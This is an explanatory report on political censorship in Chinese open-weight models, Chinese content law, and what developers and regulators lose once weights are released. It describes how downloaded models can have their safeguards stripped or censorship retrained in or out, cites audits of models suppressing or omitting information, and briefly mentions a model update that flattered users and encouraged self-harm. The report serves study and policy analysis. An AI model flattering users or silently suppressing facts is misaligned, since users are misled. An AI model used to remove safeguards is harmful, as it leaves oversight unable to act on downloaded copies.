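# Political content control and the loss of oversight over released Chinese model weights

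## Open weights, content security and what a release gives up

China requires companies that offer AI chatbots to the public to keep prohibited political material out of the answers. Many of these companies also publish the models behind their chatbots as files that anyone can download, run and alter. Neither the companies nor the Chinese government can control what people do with the copies. People outside China have already retrained some of these models to answer political questions that the originals avoided, but the government has let the releases continue.

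### Weights and open-weight release

*Beyond DeepSeek*, a Stanford brief on Chinese models, defines weights as the parameters that determine a model's output in response to an input (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025). These parameters are numbers set during training. Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing startup Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion of them. They take up 1.56 terabytes on the hosting site Hugging Face, as Willison (2026) noted in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*. An organisation with enough chips can download the files and run the model offline for as long as it likes.

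Most people use a hosted service, where the weights stay on the developer's servers and users send in questions through an app or through an API, the channel by which other software sends requests. In an open-weight release, the developer puts the weights up for download. Most such releases leave out the training code and the data, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts. Journalists and officials still often call them open source. Someone who has only the weights can run the model and train it further, but cannot rebuild it from the beginning or look up which texts the developer left out of the training data.

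Official Chinese media discuss this openly. People's Daily's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) compares a model to a brain and the weights to the values wired inside it. It explains that users can download a model, run it on their own computers and fine-tune it (train it further for their own task). So the authorities know that outsiders can change a Chinese model after release.

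The releases that matter here start with DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek, a startup from Hangzhou, published it in January 2025 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, modify and redistribute the model. Alibaba's Qwen3 followed that year on similarly loose terms. Baidu, whose chief executive had been one of China's loudest advocates of closed models, reversed course in June 2025 and published its Ernie 4.5 models, and Moonshot published Kimi K2 in July. By September 2025, according to Meinhardt and colleagues, derivatives of Chinese models made up 63% of all the new derivatives on Hugging Face. (A derivative is a model that someone has made by altering, compressing or learning from another.)

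In 2026 DeepSeek released V4, the Beijing company Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) released GLM-5.2, and Moonshot then released Kimi K3. Moonshot launched K3 as a service on 16 July and uploaded the full weights on 27 July, a day ahead of schedule, according to *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026). Two days later the state news agency Xinhua welcomed the release in *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026). By November Moonshot had published a successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, and the industry ministry put worldwide downloads of Chinese open models at more than 10 billion. In *国产大模型引领全球开源生态 累计下载量突破100亿次* (人民日报, 2026), a longer Chinese version of the People's Daily article, the head of a state research institute also boasts that China leads in the number of derivatives. That number presumably includes copies whose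 makers have removed the censorship.

### Where a developer can shape an answer

A developer can influence what a model tells users about politics in three ways. It can choose the training data, the text the model learns from in its main training run. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that models pick up most of their core knowledge at this stage. A model will therefore learn little about a subject that hardly appears in the data. The developer can then use post-training, the further training that shapes how a model answers and what it refuses. It can also put a service filter around the hosted model, using separate software to check questions before they reach the model and answers before they reach the user.

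Training data and post-training both shape the weights, so anyone who downloads the weights also gets their effects. The service filter is software on the developer's servers and is not included in the download. A developer may publish a filter alongside the model, but Casper and colleagues call such tools trivial to disable for anyone who runs the model themselves.

Human Rights in China's *China's DeepSeek AI Model Toes the Party Line* describes tests of DeepSeek's own chatbot in early 2025 on what happened in Tiananmen Square on 4 June 1989 and similar subjects. The chatbot avoided the question, refused it, gave an officially approved reply, or deleted an answer that it had already begun to show. The deletions are the most informative because the model had evidently produced the text, and a filter around the model most likely removed it.

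The deletions should stop in a downloaded copy, because it has no filter to make them. Censorship trained into the weights remains, in the form of refusal, evasion or official phrasing. TechCrunch's *No, DeepSeek isn’t uncensored if you run it locally* reports a Wired investigation that found censorship in R1 at both the application and the training level. R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers, and in a locally run copy that reasoning included an instruction to "avoid mentioning" events like the Cultural Revolution. TechCrunch also tested R1 through Groq, an outside company that runs published models on its own servers, and saw clear censorship.

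Fortune (2025) got a different result. Its reporters ran a small DeepSeek model on a laptop, and it answered questions about the Tiananmen massacre and the repression of the Uyghurs. It also gave information about Xi Jinping, which the online R1 had declined to do, though it would not say whether Xi had done anything bad, a question it did answer about Donald Trump. But the laptop model was not R1, which is far too large for a laptop. DeepSeek had made it by distillation, training Alibaba's Qwen or Meta's Llama on another model's outputs. Fortune's comparison therefore changed the weights and removed the filter at the same time, so it does not show how much of the censorship was in the filter.

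A person with the weights can also retrain them, as the American company Perplexity did with R1 in early 2025 to make R1 1776. Retraining puts all three kinds of developer influence at risk.

### What developer and regulator lose

A developer that hosts its model can, in the list that *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) gives, monitor use, limit its rate, revoke access, update safeguards, investigate abuse and shut the model down. Each of those powers ends at the downloaded copy. For political content, five losses matter:

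- Recall. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states flatly that nobody can roll back all existing copies. Hugging Face or GitHub can take a model down, which stops many casual users, but a determined person can find a copy that somebody else saved or re-hosted.
- Forced updates. In April 2025 outside testers found that an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o flattered users and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI put the previous version back for everyone. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from the same company, whose release OpenAI could not reverse. The political equivalent would be a new scandal or protest. A hosted chatbot can start blocking the subject the same day, while a copy downloaded last month goes on as before.
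- Usage logs. The developer cannot see what people ask a downloaded copy or what it answers, and has no records to hand to an official who wants them.
- Refusal of particular users. A host can ask for identification and close accounts. Publication admits everyone at once.
- Knowledge of who made which copy. After people have modified the files and passed them on, neither the developer nor the regulator can see where they went, as Cheung and Wang put it. Developers can try to embed fingerprints that identify a model's descendants, but these are harder to sustain once outsiders hold the weights.

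A regulator loses control over released copies of a model because the developer does. A government can order a company to change an answer its hosted model gives. If the company has published the weights, it can comply in its own service and in its next version, but it cannot change the copies already in circulation.

The skill needed to remove a model's safeguards is less of a barrier than one might expect, because only one person has to have it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev et al., 2026) describes how a professional team can strip the safeguards from a model and re-release it for ordinary users to download and run. Concordia AI, a Chinese AI-safety organisation, and Z.ai, which publishes model weights itself, wrote the framework together.

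On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek posted a summary of its risk policy, which was gone from its website by the next day. According to *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (观察者网 [Guancha], 2026), which relied on copies that users had saved, DeepSeek also accepts that a developer's control drops sharply after release and that service-level protections do not come with the weights. Before publishing a model, it therefore tests the model again with those protections switched off, to approximate what an outsider with the weights would have (Zhao [赵], 2026, *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”*).

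### What they keep

The hosted service remains fully under control, because a company can publish a model and still run a filtered version for the public. DeepSeek's policy treats the two as separate decisions, and approval for the hosted service does not carry over to the weights, according to *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). Control of the hosted service matters since few people own hardware that could run a model the size of Kimi K3.

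Developers and the state also control whether the next model's weights are released. In August 2026 Z.ai announced that GLM-5.3 was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards. Axios reported in *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) that selected security partners got access in the meantime. A company can also keep a model closed for commercial reasons, as Alibaba did with the strongest version of Qwen 3.6. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) has no doubt that the government could stop Chinese companies from publishing weights, "whether through legal or other means".

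The Chinese authorities also keep their power over people within reach of Chinese law, including the developer's staff and anyone in China who wants to spread what a decensored model writes. Webster notes that getting online in China, and reaching large numbers of people there, involves several layers of identity checks and surveillance. Someone who runs a private copy of the model avoids the service's filter, but the platform where they might post the output has its own filters.

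Licences add a little to the control a developer keeps after release. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K2 requires any company with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, to display the model's name in its product. A developer can enforce such a term against a large, visible business but has no practical way to enforce anything against an anonymous user.

### Content security and the word *anquan*

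Content security (*neirong anquan*) is the Chinese regulatory aim of keeping prohibited material, above all political material, from reaching the public. It differs from cybersecurity (*wangluo anquan*), which protects networks, computers and data against intrusion and disruption, and from protection against catastrophic misuse, which aims to stop people from using a model to cause mass harm, chiefly through a cyberattack or a biological or chemical weapon. For example, an accurate paragraph about the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown breaches content security but damages no computer, while working attack code for a hospital's software contains nothing political. The last two aims overlap, since a large enough cyberattack is both a cybersecurity failure and a catastrophe.

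These aims also differ in how much harm a single user can do. Content security is about the public, so one person reading a forbidden answer at home is a small breach that grows only as the answer spreads. But one person with a usable recipe for a pathogen may be enough to cause a disaster.

The distinction is easy to lose in Chinese because, as Webster says, safety and security are generally the same word, *anquan*. Xi Jinping's call at the World AI Conference in July 2026 to "ensure security and controllability" could cover censorship, network defence, runaway AI or all three. An official promise of AI *anquan* is therefore weak evidence of concern about catastrophic misuse unless the speaker names the danger. Company documents can be more specific. Under its policy, DeepSeek tests models for cyberattack, chemical and biological risk, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The list does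 not include political content, although manipulation, which includes swaying large populations by persuasion or deception, is close to it.

This section refers to three Chinese bodies. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, oversees online content and the registration of public AI services. The Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) administers export controls. By July 2026 it had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu to discuss limits on the most advanced models, according to a Reuters report cited by Cheung and Wang. TC260 is the national committee that drafts cybersecurity standards, including technical guidance on AI. It has recommended that developers of open models work with open-source communities to disclose risks and define prohibited uses.

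Chinese officials have so far accepted that they cannot enforce content security on released weights. Does that make them likely to accept the same loss of control over a model that could help someone carry out a devastating cyberattack or build a biological weapon?

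## What Chinese law requires of services and of published weights

Chinese content law imposes duties on anyone who offers an AI service to the public in mainland China, but it has no article on uploading model weights. A developer that does both, such as DeepSeek or Moonshot, faces close supervision when it runs its app but very little when it publishes the underlying model.

### The Interim Measures

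The main rules are the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which the CAC and six other central bodies issued in July 2023 and which took effect on 15 August. Article 2 covers the use of generative AI to provide text, images, audio, video or other content to the public in mainland China. It exempts companies, universities, research institutes and similar bodies that develop or use the technology without offering it to that public. A bank can therefore run a model for its own staff, and a laboratory can train one, without filing anything under the Measures.

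Article 22 defines a provider broadly. An individual can be one, and so can a company that only offers access through an API. It doesn't matter who trained the model.

The exemption for development was a late addition. The CAC's draft of April 2023 required "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" in all training data and outputs, a standard that *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) calls effectively impossible. Chinese scholars published objections and Baidu lobbied quietly. Under the final text, providers need only take effective measures to improve their training data on those points. Asia Society's *China's Emerging Approach to Regulating General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence* describes two more concessions. The final version explicitly exempts research and non-public use, and it drops a three-month deadline for retraining a model once the provider learns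 that some content is forbidden.

Article 4 requires anyone who provides or uses a generative AI service to uphold the "core socialist values", the Communist Party's official list of twelve virtues, which includes patriotism and harmony. The list of prohibited content that follows matters more in practice. It includes incitement to subvert the state or overthrow the socialist system, separatism, extremism, ethnic hatred, obscenity, false and harmful information, and anything that harms the nation's image, a category broad enough to include accurate history.

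A provider is responsible for its service's answers as the producer of the content (Article 9). If it discovers illegal content, it must stop generating and transmitting that content, correct the model (for instance by further training), and report to the authorities (Article 14). It must also warn, restrict or cut off users who break the law with the service, and keep the relevant records. A developer could not carry out these duties for a downloaded copy.

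Providers of services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" have the heaviest duty. Article 17 requires them to carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the regulator. The filing system dates from a 2022 regulation on recommendation algorithms, which decide what a news or video app shows next. By the end of 2025, according to the consultancy China Policy, companies had filed 748 generative AI services and registered another 435 applications, more than half of each in that year alone. An app must display the name of its model and the filing number.

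Article 21 mostly refers to other laws for penalties. Where those laws don't cover a violation, regulators can issue warnings, criticise a company publicly, order corrections and, in serious cases, suspend the service. Criminal law also applies. 植德律师事务所's *人工智能月刊* (2026), a law firm's monthly bulletin on AI, lists an appeal hearing in what it calls the first Chinese case of an AI service provider sentenced over pornographic content.

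Under Article 20, if a service from outside the mainland breaks the rules, the CAC notifies the relevant bodies to take technical measures against it, which in practice means blocking it. China Policy describes ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini as prohibited. Article 20 covers services that reach users in China, and gives the CAC no authority over what a foreign company does with Chinese weights for foreign customers.

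### How a company shows that it complies

TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (TC260-003), issued in February 2024, sets the limit on bad answers that the Measures leave unspecified. A company that files a service tests it against this document, either itself or through an outside assessor, and submits a report that marks each provision as met, unmet or not applicable. If the company does the testing itself, at least three responsible people, including its legal representative, must sign the report.

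GB/T 45654-2025, a national standard, succeeded it on 1 November 2025. The standard, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), comes from the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China, and its drafting organisations include DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Baidu. The T marks it as recommended, but its introduction lists support for filing among its purposes, so a company that wants to launch a chatbot has good reason to follow it. Its American translators question how enforceable the stricter provisions are in an industry that competes so fiercely and updates its models so fast.

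The standard lists 31 risks. Eight concern the core socialist values, nine discrimination, five commercial violations such as copyright infringement, and seven the rights of other people, such as privacy. The remaining two are inaccurate and useless answers in sensitive services like medicine. The company builds a keyword library and several banks of test questions based on this list, then samples the training data and the model's answers.

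| What the company prepares or tests | Figure in GB/T 45654-2025 |
|---|---|
| Sources of training data | No source in which more than 5% of the content is illegal or "unhealthy" |
| Training data after filtering | At least 96% acceptable in a manual check of 4,000 items or more; at least 98% in an automated check of 10% or more of the data |
| Keyword library | At least 10,000 entries, with 200 for each core-values risk and 100 for each discrimination risk; weekly updates |
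| General test questions | At least 2,000, with 50 for each core-values or discrimination risk and 20 for each other risk; monthly updates |
| Answers to those questions | At least 90% acceptable, in a manual and in an automated check of 1,000 questions or more each |
| Questions the model should refuse | A bank of at least 500; the model refuses at least 95% of a sample of 300 or more |
| Questions the model should answer | A bank of at least 500; the model refuses at most 5% of a sample of 300 or more |

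Only the 5% limit on data sources and the 90% pass rate appear in the body of the standard. The other figures are in an appendix labeled "for reference", and almost all of them repeat those in the 2024 document.

The 90% threshold applies to the model's raw output, which the standard defines as content that comes directly from the model without other processing, so a service filter cannot raise the score. To pass, a developer needs weights that give acceptable answers without a filter. If it publishes the same weights, the published model is censored too. The rule for services therefore also affects many of the weights that foreigners download.

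A developer could pass the first bank of refusal questions by making the model refuse anything to do with China. The second bank prevents this, because it must include questions about China's political system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs", and the model has to answer nearly all of them. The answers must also avoid the 31 risks, and the easiest way to do both is to teach the model the official line.

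A model could give prohibited answers to about half of the core-values questions in the test and still meet the pass rate, provided it made no other mistakes. If a company keeps to the minimum, 400 of its 2,000 questions concern core values, so a random sample of 1,000 contains about 200 of them, and the model may fail 100 of the 1,000. The refusal test catches some of these failures, and the CAC might not accept such a model.

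TC260-003 also required a provider that built on a third party's foundation model (a large general-purpose model that others adapt) to use one already filed with the regulator. On its face, this ruled out a public service based on foreign weights that nobody had filed in China. The 2025 standard does not contain the clause. The Measures still require foundation models from "lawful sources", without defining the term, and officials may continue to ask for a filed model.

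The 2024 document advised providers to pay attention to long-term risks, including AI that deceives people or replicates itself, and to the use of generative AI to write malware or create biological or chemical weapons, but it included no test for any of these. The 2025 standard also drops this advice, and its list of 31 risks does not mention cyberattacks or weapons. A model can therefore pass the whole content assessment without anyone checking whether it helps to build a pathogen.

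The standard covers models that run outside the developer's servers only when they are part of a service. When a provider puts a model on a phone or another device, the user must activate it through official channels. The device must check the model's output against a keyword library, keep logs, and receive updates when it connects to the network. These rules suit a phone maker that controls its own software. Someone who downloads only the weights from Hugging Face gets none of these controls, and the standard does not require the publisher to supply them.

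### Publishing the weights

China has no binding content rule for publishing weights. The Measures have no article on it, and the standards address service providers. Xinhua's *China's emerging AI regulation fosters open, safe AI future* (2025) reports on a paper in *Science* that reaches the same conclusion. The team, led by Zhu Yue of Tongji University, describes "open-source and research exemptions" under which a developer can release a model on GitHub or Hugging Face without filing it.

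Article 2 of the Measures exempts development that does not serve the public but does not mention open source, so the word "exemptions" makes the position sound firmer than it is. The scholars interpret the article to mean that a file on a download site is not yet a service. One of them, Fu Hongyu, directs AI governance research at the research institute of Alibaba, which publishes weights. According to China Policy, Fu has also argued that regulators should not copy the rules for closed models onto open ones, and should divide responsibility among developers, deployers, platforms and users. Still, the state news agency reported the paper approvingly, which suggests that officials are content with the scholars' interpretation.

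A regulator who wanted to apply the rules to published weights could find some support in the text. Providers under Article 22 include those who offer services through APIs "and other means", and a determined official might count downloads among those means. The exemption covers enterprises that "have not provided" services to the public, which makes it ambiguous for a company like DeepSeek that does provide one. If the exemption applies to each activity separately, uploading weights is outside the rules, but if it applies to the company as a whole, uploading may be covered. A regulator might also use the 2023 rules on deep synthesis (AI-generated text, images, sound and video). *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026), a survey of Chinese AI rules by lawyers at the firm Han Kun, notes that the filing duty in those rules extends to "technical supporters" of services with influence on public opinion.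 A developer that helps a Chinese app run its model could well be a technical supporter, but it would be a stretch to treat a developer as one merely because it uploaded a file.

Asia Society's paper criticizes this vagueness, objecting that the Measures give open-source providers no specific guidance and do not distinguish them from companies that sell API access. Hobbyists and students who publish models may lack the resources for assessments and algorithm registration. The large Chinese developers have since published one model after another, which has eased most of this worry. But only current practice protects them, and officials could read the Measures more strictly without amending them.

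Companies have also used this freedom to publish files that were less censored than their services. In early 2024, Yu put political questions to several Chinese models on Hugging Face and, where possible, on their developers' Chinese platforms, in *Censorship's Impact on China's Chatbots*. On Hugging Face, Alibaba's model called mocking political leaders part of a fundamental right to free speech, but on the Chinese platform it denied that this was a universal value. The Hugging Face version of 01.AI's model, Yi, did not seem censored at all, while DeepSeek's model sided with the party on both sites. The test was small and some models changed their answers when asked twice, so it is poor evidence about any one model. But the results make it unlikely that anyone was checking the uploads against the standard for services.

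Courts have begun to define when a user of open weights becomes responsible. Just Security's *Open Questions for China's Open-Source AI Regulation* describes a February 2025 ruling of the Hangzhou Internet Court against a platform that let users generate pictures of the Japanese superhero Ultraman. The platform used LoRA models, small add-ons that adapt an existing image model. The court held it liable for contributing to copyright infringement because it served end users directly, had modified an open-source model for specific uses and earned money from the results. The court relied partly on the Measures, and its reasoning would also fit political content.

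The new rules of 2026 follow this pattern. The amended Cybersecurity Law took effect in January, and 植德律师事务所 describes it as laying a foundation for AI governance. The law's article on AI makes a general commitment to support research and strengthen risk monitoring, but sets no condition for publishing a model. Rules on human-like chatbots, which 解 and colleagues treat as the latest piece of the system, likewise govern services. Under an opinion of the Supreme People's Court, summarised by Yablonskaya (2026) in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*, a provider is liable for harm from generative AI software only if it was at fault. It is unclear whether a court could find fault in publishing a model that strangers can easily alter. Export rules and proposals for tiered control would apply to the weights themselves, but they concern sensitive technology and dangerous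 capabilities more than political speech.

Enforcement has come closer to covering open models than legislation has. On 30 April 2026 the CAC announced a four-month campaign against disorder in AI applications. According to MLex's *China launches four-month crackdown targeting 'disorder' in AI applications* (2026), the first phase targeted services that had not completed their filing, weak security review and unsafe training data, among other things. Xinhua's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026) reported that by early July officials had dealt with more than 14,000 websites, apps, agents and other AI products and removed over 6 million pieces of illegal information. They had also taken down nine open-source datasets. The published totals do not list model weights separately.

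The datasets came down because Chinese hosting sites answer to the CAC. China Policy reports that the regulator's campaigns now extend to open-source communities, and that officials can penalise a host for failing to verify its users' identities or to remove problematic datasets and models promptly. The CAC can therefore press Chinese hosts such as ModelScope, Alibaba's counterpart to Hugging Face, to delete a decensored model that an official finds objectionable. Copies on Hugging Face stay up, although people in China need a way around the national firewall to reach them.

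### One file, four users

Suppose a developer in Hangzhou publishes the weights of a new model, and four parties use the same file.

The developer's own Chinese app is a public service, so every duty described above applies to it. Before launch, the developer must assess the model, test its raw answers and file with the regulator. After launch, it must monitor users, label generated images and video, handle complaints and correct the model when prohibited content gets through. It could not lawfully switch the app to a decensored copy. Such a copy would probably fail the refusal test, and the developer would have to record that failure because the standard requires a new in-house assessment after every important update.

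Suppose a start-up in Chengdu downloads the weights and builds a homework assistant for the public. Although it trained nothing, it is a provider and is responsible for what the assistant writes. It needs either its own filing or a registration, which is a lighter procedure for applications that call on a model already filed. To be listed in Huawei's app store, it will have to show that it has done this, because Huawei told the CAC during the 2026 campaign that it had added a special check for filing. Using a filed model helps because the developer has already done the hardest part of the work. Decensoring the copy removes that advantage, because the developer's test results no longer describe the model. It is also the kind of modification that counted against the platform in Hangzhou. The start-up might try to put a strict filter around the decensored weights. The 2024 document accepted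 alternative measures if the company could prove that they achieved the same effect, but the 2025 standard has no such provision and tests the output before any filter.

An engineer in Shanghai who runs the model at home on rented or borrowed hardware offers nothing to the public, so the Measures do not require an assessment, a filing or a keyword library. They also do not forbid removing the censorship. Legal risk begins when the engineer shares the model or its output. If the engineer posts the model's account of 1989 on a Chinese social network, the ordinary rules on online speech apply, whether a person or a model wrote it. If friends of friends start using the model through a public web page, the engineer becomes a provider, because the definition includes individuals. Uploading the decensored file is the hardest case. It is not a service under the reasoning that protects the original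 developer, but a Chinese host may have to delete the file, and an engineer living in Shanghai would be unwise to count on the same protection as a national champion.

If a company in California builds the weights into a product for American customers, Chinese content law does not apply, and the only Chinese terms the company must follow are those of the developer's licence. This is still true if the company decensors its copy, which is why Perplexity could publish R1 1776 without permission from the Chinese government. If the company offered the product to people in mainland China, Article 20 would apply, and the CAC could have the product blocked whether or not the company had modified the weights.

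The Measures do not require the developer in Hangzhou to trace the decensored copies or answer for them. Its duty to correct illegal content applies to the service it provides. It could publish the next version the following month under the same rules.

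## How political censorship is trained into models and measured

Since early 2025, researchers have tested how censored the published weights of Chinese models are. Their results depend heavily on what they count as censorship and on whether they ran the model themselves or queried it on someone else's server.

### Four behaviours

Chinese chatbots and models avoid political subjects in four main ways. One is a service filter, which is software around the model that can block its answers. For *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues asked Alibaba's Qwen chatbot who the leader of China was. The server sent their browser the model's answer, which named Xi Jinping, but the page showed only a warning about inappropriate content.

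A refusal can also come from the weights. In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-R1 to discuss the historical significance of Tiananmen Square. The model apologised and wrote that it could not answer. The researchers were studying the published weights, so no filter was involved.

The same R1 weights answered a question about the history of Taiwan's independence movement with the official line that Taiwan had always been part of China and that reunification would surely come. A test that counts only refusals would record this as a normal answer.

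Finally, a model can silently omit facts. Pan and Xu's *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* describes a Chinese model's reply to a question about government censorship of the internet. The reply repeated the official line that the government manages the internet in accordance with the law, and left out the Great Firewall, which blocks foreign websites. These two behaviours often occur together. Omission is the hardest of the four behaviours to measure, because the tester has to know what a full answer would contain.

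False answers are harder to classify. In Pan and Xu's study, one Chinese model's output described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist. That may be censorship, but a weak model can produce the same error because it lacks the information. The American models in the study gave completely inaccurate answers 6 to 10% of the time.

### Testing through an API and testing the weights

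A tester who uses an API cannot see what the developer's software does between question and answer. Besides filtering, it may add hidden instructions or replace the model's reply with a stock sentence. The server sometimes reports a block, as when DeepSeek's API returns the error message "Content Exists Risk". But DeepSeek's website showed no warning when it blocked a question, and Ablove and colleagues had to read the network traffic to tell the filter's message from a refusal by the model. It is even harder to tell whether the model itself is the source of an answer that repeats the official line or leaves information out, since a hidden instruction can cause either without leaving a trace in the reply.

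A tester who runs a downloaded copy controls all the software, so whatever the model writes comes from the weights and the tester's own settings. The tester can then put the same questions to the hosted version to see what the service adds. Naseh and colleagues did roughly this with QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba. When run locally, the model clearly refused only 13 of 10,030 sensitive questions in English. It was much stricter on Alibaba's website, though they give no figure.

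A local test cannot show whether the censorship in the weights came from skewed training data or from deliberate post-training.

### What the service filters catch

Ablove and colleagues studied the filters of five chatbots: Baidu's, DeepSeek, ByteDance's Doubao, Moonshot's Kimi and Qwen. With three experts on Chinese information controls, they wrote 80 questions in English, Simplified Chinese and Traditional Chinese. In March 2025 they asked each chatbot every version of each question five times and decrypted the traffic between their browser and the chatbots' servers.

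The filters acted at up to three points: on the question, around a web search, and while the answer was arriving. Baidu's chatbot blocked 186 of the 240 versions at least once, Kimi 117, DeepSeek 88, Qwen 62 and Doubao 14. Every service except Baidu's rejected the question "What happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989?" in both forms of Chinese before the model could process it.

Blocks on questions were very consistent from one run to the next, but blocks on answers varied. Of the 349 queries that had an answer blocked at least once, only 29 had it blocked in all five runs, which makes sense because a model words its answer differently each time. With DeepSeek and Qwen, the filter often acted so late that the browser had already received nearly the whole answer. These hosted models were therefore still producing text that their operators would not show, so training alone had not made them compliant.

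The study counted only blocks by the filters. If a model refused a question itself or recited the official position, there was nothing for its filter to block, so Doubao's low count does not show that it is the least censored of the five.

### DeepSeek-R1 through the API

In *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025) tested R1 through DeepSeek's API in February and March 2025. They asked it in Mandarin to comment on each of 646 topics as a social issue in China. The topics came from China Digital Times, which archives material censored in China. They also used 20 control topics, such as the 2021 blockage of the Suez Canal.

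The API returned an error for four of the sensitive topics and an empty reply for eight. Qiu and colleagues then compared R1's other answers with the reasoning that preceded them. For 72 topics, about 11%, the reasoning contained words from the topic but the answer contained none of them. This never happened with the controls. It happened most with topics about the legal system, politics and history, and not at all with topics about technology or the environment.

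A keyword count is a crude measure, since an answer can discuss a subject without using the keywords. But Qiu and colleagues looked at these answers more closely and found that most of the topics involved criticism of the government or its leaders, or calls for collective action.

They also tried to measure subtler omissions. They gave R1's reasoning to DeepSeek-V3, the company's general-purpose model, and treated V3's output as the answer R1 should have given. R1's real answers more often lacked words like "government" and "transparency", and more often contained words like "innovation" that are common in the People's Daily. Much of this may not be censorship, because the missing words also include "review", "suggestion" and "improve", which V3 would probably have used if it had mistaken the reasoning for a draft and critiqued it.

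The audit shows that R1's service left material out of its answers, but it cannot show at what stage this happened. DeepSeek has only briefly described how R1 gets from its reasoning to its answer, and Qiu and colleagues could not tell whether a filter operates between the two.

### DeepSeek-R1 on its own

Naseh and colleagues first looked at an existing set of 1,156 prompts on sensitive Chinese subjects. R1 censored many of them, but OpenAI's o3-mini-high censored about 83%. Many of the prompts asked for something harmful, so a refusal was weak evidence of Chinese political censorship.

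They therefore built a new set of questions about sensitive topics, collected from Reddit, Twitter and GPT-4o. They removed any question that at least one of three American models flagged as unsafe, then put the rest to R1 and kept only those it censored, which left 10,030 questions in English. The set is useful for studying how R1 censors, but not for measuring how often, because it contains only questions that R1 censored.

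R1 gave an official-line answer to 97.3% of these questions and refused 2.7%. The Chinese content standards limit refusals, which would favour this pattern.

To test how consistent the censorship was, Naseh and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write 30 new questions for each of 96 categories. R1 censored every question in 66 of the categories and more than 90% of the questions in 86. The lowest rate was 67%, for the Great Leap Forward, Mao's disastrous industrialisation campaign.

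When the 10,030 questions were translated, R1 censored 99.57% of them in Chinese, 81.34% in Korean and 61.16% in Farsi. The questions were chosen because they were censored in English, so the rate could only stay level or fall in translation, but the Chinese figure suggests that this effect is small. The lower rates in Korean and Farsi are more likely because the training covered English and Chinese thoroughly and carried over less well to other languages.

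R1's trained censorship applied mainly to direct questions about these subjects. When Naseh and colleagues asked it to summarise or translate 1,965 articles that had disappeared from the Chinese internet and 55 Wikipedia pages on sensitive subjects, they saw no censorship.

The most useful comparison is with V3, which censored only 13.4% of the same questions. DeepSeek built R1 and V3 on the same main training run, so the text used in that run can't explain the difference, and post-training probably does. The comparison exaggerates the gap somewhat, because Naseh and colleagues chose questions that R1 had failed on and ran V3 on Microsoft's cloud service rather than on their own machines. But neither choice seems likely to explain a gap of more than 80 points.

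### Reasoning that stops at once

When R1 censored a question, it usually answered without reasoning first. Rager, Wendler and colleagues call this "thought suppression" in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025). They studied it in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that DeepSeek distilled from R1.

In a balanced sample of 300 refusals and ordinary answers, the reasoning was empty in 96% of the refusals. But only 60% of the replies with empty reasoning were refusals. The rest included short answers to harmless questions and longer answers that followed official positions. When Rager and colleagues forced the model to skip its reasoning on 100 harmless questions, it refused only three, although skipping raised the probability that an answer would begin with an apology. Empty reasoning therefore looks more like a sign of a memorised reply than a cause of censorship.

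Their findings are hard to reconcile with those of Naseh and colleagues, who found that the same distilled model censored only 0.15% of their 10,030 questions. The evidence for the pattern of empty reasoning is stronger for R1 itself, because Naseh and colleagues also saw it there.

R1 can also reach the official line through its reasoning. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), which scores models on questions about Taiwan's sovereignty, quotes R1 reasoning that it must "accurately convey the core position of the One China principle". R1 scored 0 out of 10 in both Chinese and English, while DeepSeek's earlier chat model scored 5 in Chinese. The study suggests that better reasoning comes with more thorough censorship, but QwQ-32B, also a reasoning model, refused almost nothing when run locally.

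### How little training it takes

Naseh and colleagues also trained censorship into a small Qwen model. They mixed censored answers about Taiwan from R1 into a set of 1,000 examples designed to improve the model's reasoning. With 30 such answers added, the model gave censored answers to 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan. It scored 81.2% on a standard mathematics test, compared with 84.6% when trained without the censored answers, and its scores on two other tests changed little or rose slightly.

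Stock refusals were even easier to teach. Training on ten of them produced a censorship rate of 98.5%, compared with 82% for ten official-line answers. The training also led the model to censor other Chinese political subjects and sometimes skip its reasoning on unrelated science questions.

A developer that needs to add a new taboo before its next release can therefore do so with few resources, at least in a small model, and so can anyone else who has the weights. In 2025 Huawei and researchers at Zhejiang University retrained R1 into a stricter model called DeepSeek-R1-Safe. Gizmodo's *DeepSeek Model 'Nearly 100% Successful' at Avoiding Controversial Topics*, which relays a Reuters report, says that they used 1,000 of Huawei's Ascend chips and that DeepSeek was not involved. Perplexity had earlier done the reverse, retraining R1 into a less restricted model called R1 1776.

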